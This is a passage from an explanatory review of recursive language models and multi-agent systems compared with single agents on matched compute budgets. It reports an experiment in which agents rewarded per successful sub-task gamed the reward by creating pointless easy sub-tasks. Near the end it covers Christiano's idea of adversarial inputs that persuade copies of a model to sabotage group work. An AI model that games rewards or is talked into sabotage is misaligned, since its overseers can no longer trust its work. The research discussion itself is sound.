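| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but depth here is a property of the problem, so the table doesn't compare shallow and deep splits of the same question. The individual steps also got harder as depth increased. Among the nested answers with a valid format, the share of wrong steps rose from 34% at depth 1 to 80% at depth 3. Deeper problems meant copying a longer expression at each step, and GPT-3 made more mistakes with the brackets. On word problems with five options, where the solver also has to work out which calculations to do, GPT-3 scored 22.5% at best, barely above chance.

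Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a less exact task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise passages, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge a single step without reading the book, which is the kind of supervision Christiano and colleagues had wanted. The summaries were usually sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A clue in chapter 2 may look unimportant until chapter 30, and if the first summary leaves it out, later summaries can't restore it.

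Splitting a question can also make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered sub-questions in a single text, and in the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on the reasoning. They also checked how easily misleading hints swayed the model.

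Factored decomposition was the most faithful method. It was less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but more accurate than answering without any reasoning. Answering each sub-question in isolation probably explains both the faithfulness and the loss of accuracy. A model that sees only "How heavy is a brick?" can't adjust its answer to fit a hint about the main question, but it also can't use helpful details from that question, such as what the brick is made of. Someone who needs to check an answer might accept the lower accuracy, since reasoning that the model didn't use is little help in finding a mistake.

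### Recursive Language Models

Newer models can write code that determines how a task is split. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a method that stores a long input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The model is given only the text's length and opening. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. The replies go into other variables, so the model can count, sort or pass them on without reading them all.

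At a maximum depth of 0, the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At depth 2 and above, the models it calls have their own Python sessions and can make further calls. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling almost every entry in a long list and then working with the totals. OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

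| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary prompt | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
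| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement over an ordinary prompt came from the Python session alone, especially on BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents were far too long for either model to read at once. Extra depth helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs, the task with the most comparisons. But Qwen3-Coder did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to syntax errors in its code. At depth 1 only the first model writes code, but at greater depths its sub-calls do too, so errors in their code can also cause failures.

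Some of the differences could be due to chance. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries. The CodeQA scores are all even numbers, which suggests the test has 50 questions, so GPT-5's drop from 66 to 58 would be a difference of four questions.

The depths are also only limits, so a model allowed to go three levels deep can still stop after one. GPT-5's average cost on BrowseComp-Plus fell from $0.99 at depth 1 to $0.51 at depth 3. By the free-disposal argument, a higher limit can't worsen the results of a model that goes deeper only when that helps. Qwen3-Coder evidently didn't limit itself this way. It already delegated so readily that Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its instructions, because without one it would make thousands of calls for basic tasks.

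How a model splits a problem can matter more than whether it splits the problem at all. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6% when it could write code and make sub-calls. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With hints on how to decompose the problems, the model beat its original score in every subject and reached 65.6% overall.

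### A smaller reproduction

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) repeated part of this work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on OOLONG and on S-NIAH, which only requires finding a phrase or number hidden in a long irrelevant text.

| Task and model | Ordinary prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
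| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

The only gain over an ordinary prompt was DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, which may mostly reflect better formatting. Wang read the output from a run in which DeepSeek had scored 0 out of 20 and saw that the model had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format.

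Each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop on S-NIAH from depth 1 to depth 2 was a difference of three questions. Its total fall from 20 correct answers to 14 is harder to explain by chance. The OOLONG texts were also at most half as long as those Zhang and colleagues used, which left less room for recursion to help. The results are still good evidence that recursion can hurt when a model can already do the task in one go.

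Splitting further was also slow. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds with an ordinary prompt to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one depth-2 attempt, it had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text. At some point in its calls it stopped using the text, and after more than four minutes it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another case, Kimi K2 returned the code for printing its answer instead of the answer.

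### What deep recursion makes possible

There is a theoretical reason to want more depth despite these results. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that deep recursion lets a model with a limited context compute much more. In the paper's setting, a model can pause, give a sub-question to a fresh copy of itself, and later receive only the answer. The paused text is stored and doesn't count towards the limit.

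Let S be the length of the context, which must be at least the length of the input. With no limit on depth, such models can solve every problem that a computer can solve in time 2^(O(S)), where O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S. With a fixed maximum depth, they can solve only problems that can be solved with O(S) memory. A single model can solve these too if it regularly summarises its notes and discards the originals. Computer scientists widely believe that unlimited depth lets the models solve more problems than a fixed maximum depth does.

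A simplified example shows where the extra power comes from. A computation can be written as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above. A call can find one entry by making further calls for those few, which make calls for the entries they depend on, and so on up to the starting row. Each call needs only the input and its row and column numbers, not the whole table. For a million rows, the row number takes just 20 binary digits.

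Splitting sub-questions this way requires an enormous number of calls. A million rows require a million levels of recursion. If each entry depends on three others and no call can reuse another's answer, even 20 rows take about 3.5 billion calls. Storing answers for reuse would avoid most of this repetition, but the theorem's basic model doesn't do this.

The theorem also assumes that every call is right. It shows that a model exists whose internal settings carry out each step perfectly, but not that training would find those settings or come close. Over a million calls, even very rare errors are likely to spoil the result, so a problem can be solvable in principle at a depth where a real model almost always fails. For a question like those in S-NIAH, which fits in the context anyway, the added power doesn't help and the extra calls only add chances to fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge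 that errors can accumulate with depth, but point out that recursion also offers some protection, because a parent call never receives its child's reasoning and so can't be confused by mistakes in it.

One test of the idea used logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values to the variables satisfies a list of conditions. A small Qwen model was trained to try a value for one variable, pass the simplified puzzle to a copy of itself, and try the opposite value if that failed. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The hard puzzles had more conditions than any in training. GPT-4o scored 48.8% on them, but it had no special training for the task.

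A second test, on a 4 × 4 Go board, separates the two effects more clearly. Yang and colleagues trained small models to reproduce a solver's entire search. The recursive model never needed more than 54 tokens of context at once, compared with 16,356 for a model that kept everything in one text. The recursive model reproduced 91.8% of searches correctly, and the other model 73.4%. On searches longer than those in training, these figures fell to 38.5% and 1.0%. Recursion solved the problem of limited context, but the recursive model still made mistakes in most of the longer searches.

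### Training models to recurse

Zhang and colleagues and Wang mostly tested models not specifically trained to recurse. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues examined what such training can add. They trained two kinds of small model to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), using the same calculations for both. One kind saw all the earlier working at every step, while the recursive kind saw only its current sub-question.

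On calculations no longer than those in training, the recursive model and the model given the full context were both almost perfect. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the other 14.2%. At more than five times the limit, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%. A model given the full context can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that usually happens to equal the answer. The recursive model isn't given that value, so it has to learn the calculation. Its accuracy fell only on the longest problems, where some of the sub-questions were longer than any in its training.

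These models learned from examples of correct splits. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, instead let a model invent its own sub-tasks and learn by trial and error. Every copy of the model in the tree earned a reward for succeeding at its own task, and in some experiments also a bonus based on the share of its sub-tasks that succeeded. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful sub-tasks rather than the share, the model learned to create many easy, pointless ones, and its success on the real task collapsed.

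In one test, agents had to craft an item whose ingredients also had to be crafted, sometimes through nine levels. After training on medium tasks, the recursive agent solved 88% of hard ones, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same tasks with enough context to solve them. On hard tasks that both solved, the recursive agent took 694 steps and the single agent took 252, so the recursive agent's advantage came partly from a larger budget. It still finished in less than half the time, because most of its sub-tasks could run in parallel. On web research questions, where each search depends on the last, the recursive agent succeeded on 40%, compared with 24% for the single agent, but took about 18 times as long on the questions that both answered.

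The trained agents also adjusted their depth to the task. They went deeper on harder crafting tasks, sometimes beyond the six levels allowed in training. On a version of OOLONG based on transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, nearly all successful attempts used a single level, since splitting the transcript once was enough.

It also helps if the model can tell whether a sub-task has succeeded, because it can then catch bad answers before combining them and doesn't need every leaf to be right the first time. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had each parent write success criteria before its child started work, and trained the parent to write criteria that ranked successful attempts above failed ones. This raised scores by an average of 5.4 points on the crafting benchmark and 13.1 points on another, compared with strong recursive agents. Using the criteria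 to choose among several attempts at each sub-task added another 2.4 points on the second benchmark.

Simply telling a model to recurse can backfire. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) gave models four tasks in a row, and the models had to solve each one to unlock the next. They tested RLM-27B, a Qwen model they had already trained to work using Python sessions and sub-calls. It solved individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it should have completed all four at least 90% of the time if nothing else interfered.

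| Model | No advice | Hint to recurse | Trained to recurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |
| Original Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |

Without the hint, RLM-27B attempted all four tasks in one session and completed them far less often than its success rate on single tasks would suggest. Recursion meant solving one task and handing the rest to a fresh copy of the model. The hint made results worse for both models, and training helped only RLM-27B. The original Qwen model solved individual tasks just 57.7% of the time, so learning to hand tasks on was not enough for it.

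### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

Researchers who build game-playing programs met a similar problem decades earlier. A chess program typically looks several moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best move. This procedure is called minimax. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently showed that in some mathematical models of games, searching deeper with imperfect estimates makes the program choose worse moves, an effect Nau called pathology.

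A simple model shows how this can happen. The player about to move always has two possible moves, and every position is either won or lost for that player. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose that 61.8% of positions are won at every level, since this share stays constant from one level to the next. Suppose also that the program has a 10% chance of misjudging each position at the bottom of its search, independently of the others.

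| Levels searched | Error rate at the top |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.4% |

To recognise a lost position, the program has to judge both of the positions that follow correctly, so small error rates roughly double, as in a tree where every leaf has to be right. In a won position, a mistake about one move often doesn't matter if the other also wins, so small error rates shrink by about a quarter. Since the two kinds of position alternate, small errors grow by about 24% per level on average. For deeper search to break even, the error in the estimates would therefore have to fall by about a fifth with each level, which is much less than half.

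Real games usually meet this condition. In the model, a position's value reveals little about its neighbours, but in chess a player with a large advantage usually has several good moves. If two moves win and the program misjudges each 10% of the time independently, it misjudges both only 1% of the time. Estimates also tend to improve as the search goes deeper. A position is hard to assess in the middle of an exchange of pieces and much easier to assess once the exchange is over, and checkmate needs no estimate. As a result, chess programs have long played better when they search deeper.

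Looking further ahead can still lead to worse decisions, even in games where it usually helps. *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), by Nau and four colleagues, found such situations in all three games it studied: chess (two endgames), the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

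## Do several agents beat one agent with the same budget?

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a team, unlike in a recursive process, agents can read one another's work, comment on it and change their minds. More agents can do more work at once, but they use part of the budget to message one another.

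*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four common ways of arranging several agents. (This Kim is not the first author of the work on correlated errors.) Suppose three agents have to work out how a merger will affect a company.

- Independent. Each agent works alone and sends a report to an aggregator, which joins the reports together without comparing them or taking a vote.
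- Centralised. A lead agent, the orchestrator, gives one agent the news coverage, another the company's official filings and another its operations. They report only to the orchestrator, which checks and combines their findings and can send them out again.
- Decentralised. Nobody leads. Every agent reads what all the others have written and responds, for several rounds, until the group settles on an answer.
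- Hybrid. An orchestrator directs the work, but the agents can also send some messages directly to each other.

The messages are ordinary text, usually a finding or a summary, so the recipient doesn't see most of what the sender has read.

### Counting the cost of discussion

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as using about 2m tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. In a discussion, several agents read each message, so token use rises quickly.

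Suppose K agents answer a question, then read one another's latest answers and revise their own, for T rounds in total. Let r be the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt, with the question making up the rest. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that the same tokens would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts. Five agents write 15 answers in three rounds, but if r is one half, the whole discussion costs as much as 35 attempts. A fair comparison would be with a vote over 35 attempts. Many studies have instead compared teams with a single attempt, which gives the team a large advantage before anyone sends a message.

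### Results on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks. One model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than a single agent. The table shows average success rates.

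| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (computing tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |

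The relative changes Kim and colleagues report range from a gain of 80.8% for the centralised team on financial analysis (from 34.9% to 63.1%) to a loss of 70.0% for the independent team on PlanCraft (from 56.8% to 17.0%). Decentralised teams did best on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%), though not by much.

The agents' records suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did necessary work. On financial questions, a single agent searched one source after another without exploring any in depth. A team could cover news, filings and operations in parallel, and the orchestrator needed only the agents' conclusions.

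### Do the general rules hold up?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to find rules that apply across tasks. One rule is that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The average results only partly fit this rule. Decentralised teams improved on the single agent's 63% on office tasks, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, even though it succeeded only 34% of the time there.

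The 45% threshold is also very uncertain. It comes from dividing two regression coefficients, 0.040 by 0.236, which puts it 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 measures how much the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent improves, and it stopped being statistically significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. They cite another coefficient that stayed significant as support for the threshold, but it shows that scores are higher where the single agent's score is higher, which would be true even if teams helped equally everywhere.

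Chance can also produce a similar pattern, because a team looks good when the single agent it is compared with scores low by bad luck. Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule held for 94% of model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but they used only 20 tasks from each, so luck could move a score by 20 percentage points.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination hardly improve the predictions. The full version correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out, but those came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used in the fit. It predicted scores poorly on a benchmark it had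 not been fitted to.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task failure rate could only have about doubled, since the single agent already failed about half the tasks, and it rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the regression, neither error amplification (p = 0.66) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was significant, though its combination with the single agent's score was (p = 0.02). The independent teams were also unusually weak because their aggregator never compared the reports, so their results are little guide to how well independent attempts followed by a vote would do.

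Another problem is that the budgets were small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn. A hybrid team took 44.3, which leaves about 110, hardly enough to think about a problem and explain it to another agent. Larger teams would have even fewer tokens per turn, since the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

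On the other hand, the matching may have favoured teams by letting them use more tokens in total. Hybrid teams had nearly the same average success rate as single agents (45.2% and 46.6%) but only about a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens. They must have used almost five times as many tokens, presumably in part to read messages.

### Raising the budget

Varying the budget helps show how much a small budget handicaps a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did this with four models and two sets of questions that require connecting several facts. Each team as a whole had the same limit on thinking tokens as a single agent. Thinking tokens exclude the question and the final answer.

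In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and workers solved them in order. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. The role-based team had two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Ensemble |
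|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams could do much useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single agent was ahead on average, but with 10,000 tokens the debate, role-based and ensemble teams were all within a percentage point of it. This suggests that small budgets hold teams back, but that larger budgets only bring them level with the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, debate did slightly better than the single agent at 10,000 tokens on both sets of questions.

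These were upper limits, and single agents usually used fewer thinking tokens than teams. A single agent that used its whole allowance might have done better. When Tran and Kiela prompted single agents to analyse the question more before answering, Gemini models often improved, but the other models mostly didn't.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. An agent's message comes from what that agent has read and thought, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent already had. This is the data processing inequality, and it implies that an ideal reasoner with all the material does at least as well as one who sees only the messages.

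Like Good's theorem, this argument is about an ideal reasoner. A real model can lose track of important details in a long or messy text, and then a good summary may help. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random tokens. The single agent was more accurate when 30% of the text was replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent remained more accurate.

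### Anthropic's research team

Teams look much better when they can use a larger budget than a single agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes the system behind Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and sends out subagents to work in parallel. It reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

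This comparison did not use equal token budgets. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. A typical team would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic writes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain comes from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from extra tokens. To find out, Anthropic would have to give a single agent the team's whole token budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's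 token budget did.

A team may still be the most practical way to use a large budget. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can read far more than one agent can hold at once, and working in parallel saves time. These advantages matter most when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. Anthropic considers coding less suitable for teams of agents, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*.

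### Debate among copies

Subagents that search different sources bring back different facts. In a debate among copies, every agent usually has the same question and the same information, so any benefit has to come from the discussion itself. (A debate in which one side may be dishonest raises other problems.)

Du and colleagues introduced debate in 2023 and found it more accurate than a single chain of reasoning. Their original set-up had three agents and two rounds, so it produced six answers per question. In 2024, Huang and colleagues (not the group that studied best-of-N) compared debate with self-consistency on GSM8K, using the same number of answers for each, and debate did no better (recounted in Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*).

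*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers compared a vote on the initial answers with votes taken after the copies had read one another's answers and revised their own. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
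| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate starts with the same kind of answers that voting uses and then spends more compute on them, but here it gave worse results on average. It did help on some benchmarks. For example, two rounds of debate raised Qwen's accuracy on everyday knowledge questions from 83.0% to 85.7%. With a larger Qwen model, debate and voting were about equally accurate on the two benchmarks tested.

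Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model in which agents count one another's answers. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers, its own and four from agents like itself, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three are correct and two are wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance stays at 60%. A single debate can raise the chance to 80% if all five answers are correct, or lower it to 40% if only one is, but such changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

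In this example, a vote of five agents is right 68% of the time before they read one another's answers and 67% afterwards. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they have all moved towards the same answers, so their errors are more strongly correlated.

The model's agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. In a real debate, good arguments could persuade more agents than bad ones, which would raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues found instead that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. But on simple arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time before debate and only 76% after two rounds, below the 81% of a single agent. The counting model doesn't predict such a large loss, so some of the discussion was probably misleading.

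### How discussion turns right answers wrong

Whether discussion helps depends on how often it corrects agents and how often it misleads them. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion then lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever it is already above

a / (a + b).

If a is 30% and b is 10%, this threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, but agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. This would produce a ceiling like the one Kim and colleagues report. But the ceiling would depend on how easily the agents give up correct answers, so there is little reason to expect it to be 45% for every model and task.

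Protecting correct answers should therefore help. Choi and colleagues first tried a rule that froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. In practice nobody knows which answers are correct, so they also tried using the majority as a guide. Agents kept any answer that matched the majority under one rule, and adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time under another. Both rules raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds to about 76%, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

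Discussion can also make agreement a worse sign of accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. After debating, all five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Someone who checks only the questions the agents disagree on would miss many more errors after the debate.

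### Evidence that teams can use compute better

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to using several agents. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of agents and rounds, and estimated each method's processing time. Generating one answer per question gave 64.3% accuracy. With budgets up to about 20 times as large, the best result was 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents.

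In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer the question, each further layer of copies reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones, and a final copy writes a single answer. The best version used three layers of five copies, plus the final copy. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest budget tested. Copies in each layer see only the previous layer's answers, whereas in debate the history grows with every round. This may be why extra layers helped while extra rounds of debate did not reliably help.

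The quality of the initial work mattered more than that of the final aggregator. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced only the final copy with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. When they used the small model for every copy except the final one, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

The gains over self-consistency were modest, at 1.3 percentage points for debate and 2.7 for mixture-of-agents. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. The methods answered the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than those margins suggest, but debate's lead could easily be chance. Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on another benchmark and with the smaller model.

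Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests the opposite. On MMLU-Pro, mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points less accurate than a vote using the same number of tokens. Debate was 1.5 points less accurate, which could be due to chance. This version of mixture-of-agents had only two layers, and the study counted tokens instead of processing time, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither main experiment used a model that reasons at length before answering, so the results may not apply to teams of newer models.

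Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, including those of Kim, Tran, Choi and Wunderlich. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than a vote over several samples or a single agent on a matched budget. Teams scored higher on average only in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues. The choice of comparison made a large difference. Of the 123 cases where a team beat a single quick answer and the study also reported a vote, the vote matched or beat the team in 53. The nine studies are not a representative sample, since six of them were designed to examine teams sceptically.

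### When the agents know different things

A team has a clearer potential advantage when no member has all the information. Voting can't combine separate pieces of evidence, so the agents have to communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles in which all five agents saw four clues pointing to a wrong answer. Six other clues pointed to the right answer, but each agent saw only two of them.

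| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over 30 answers, each based on one agent's clues | 1.0% |
| Debate, for about the same number of tokens | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages taken from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Random guessing among four options | 25.0% |
| Single agent with all the clues | 92.5% |

Debate did much better than voting, but still worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the puzzles, so the group usually lacked the full evidence. Irrelevant messages gave better results than real ones, perhaps because real messages reinforced the wrong answer that most agents already favoured. When the evidence fits into one agent's context, as it did here, giving that agent everything works far better. A single agent used 777 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 23,600 for the debate.

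The model in this test was small, and nobody had trained it to share information. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI observed that many agent teams were still built mainly from prompts, and predicted that developers would start training models to work together (*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, 2025). Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that such training could matter a lot, since their agents learned when to hand work to copies of themselves.

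There is very little evidence on how larger teams compare with one agent on the same budget. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of dozens or hundreds of the newest agents with a single agent on the same total budget.

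Comparing several agents with one agent on the same budget would be hard, because one agent can't just read a hundred times as much text. It would have to summarise its notes and continue, or make many separate attempts and choose among them. If a team beat a poorly organised single agent, the reason might be better notes or better selection, so the researchers would need to give the single agent the best available methods for both.

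## Can extra steps spread manipulation?

The debating copies in the last section misled one another by accident. A worker can also fail because something in the input misleads it, and then repeating the work may not help. Paul Christiano, who had proposed training AI systems on the answers of a group of copies, explained the difference by imagining many copies of himself. One day in a million, he might feel an urge to sabotage the group's work. Several copies are very unlikely to feel it at once, so the others can correct the one that does. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, it will persuade every copy that reads it.

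Christiano called such an input an attack. Security amplification means organising workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Making random lapses rarer is a separate problem, which he called reliability amplification.

### Keeping every piece simpler than an attack

Christiano proposes splitting each query until no worker reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k₀ the complexity of queries too simple to split further. If k₀ is below kₐ and the group can split every query more complex than k₀, workers see only safe pieces. A successful attack on the group would have to be more complex than kₐ. Building groups out of groups might raise the required complexity until nobody could find an attack.

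The plan needs a way to measure complexity. Christiano imagined a person making up queries at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious, and let μ(Q) be the probability of getting query Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A query that turns up once in a thousand tries therefore has a complexity of about 10 bits. Half the time, the person thinks of some other query and returns one of the N sub-queries that come up in answering it. The probability of a sub-query Q′ is then at least

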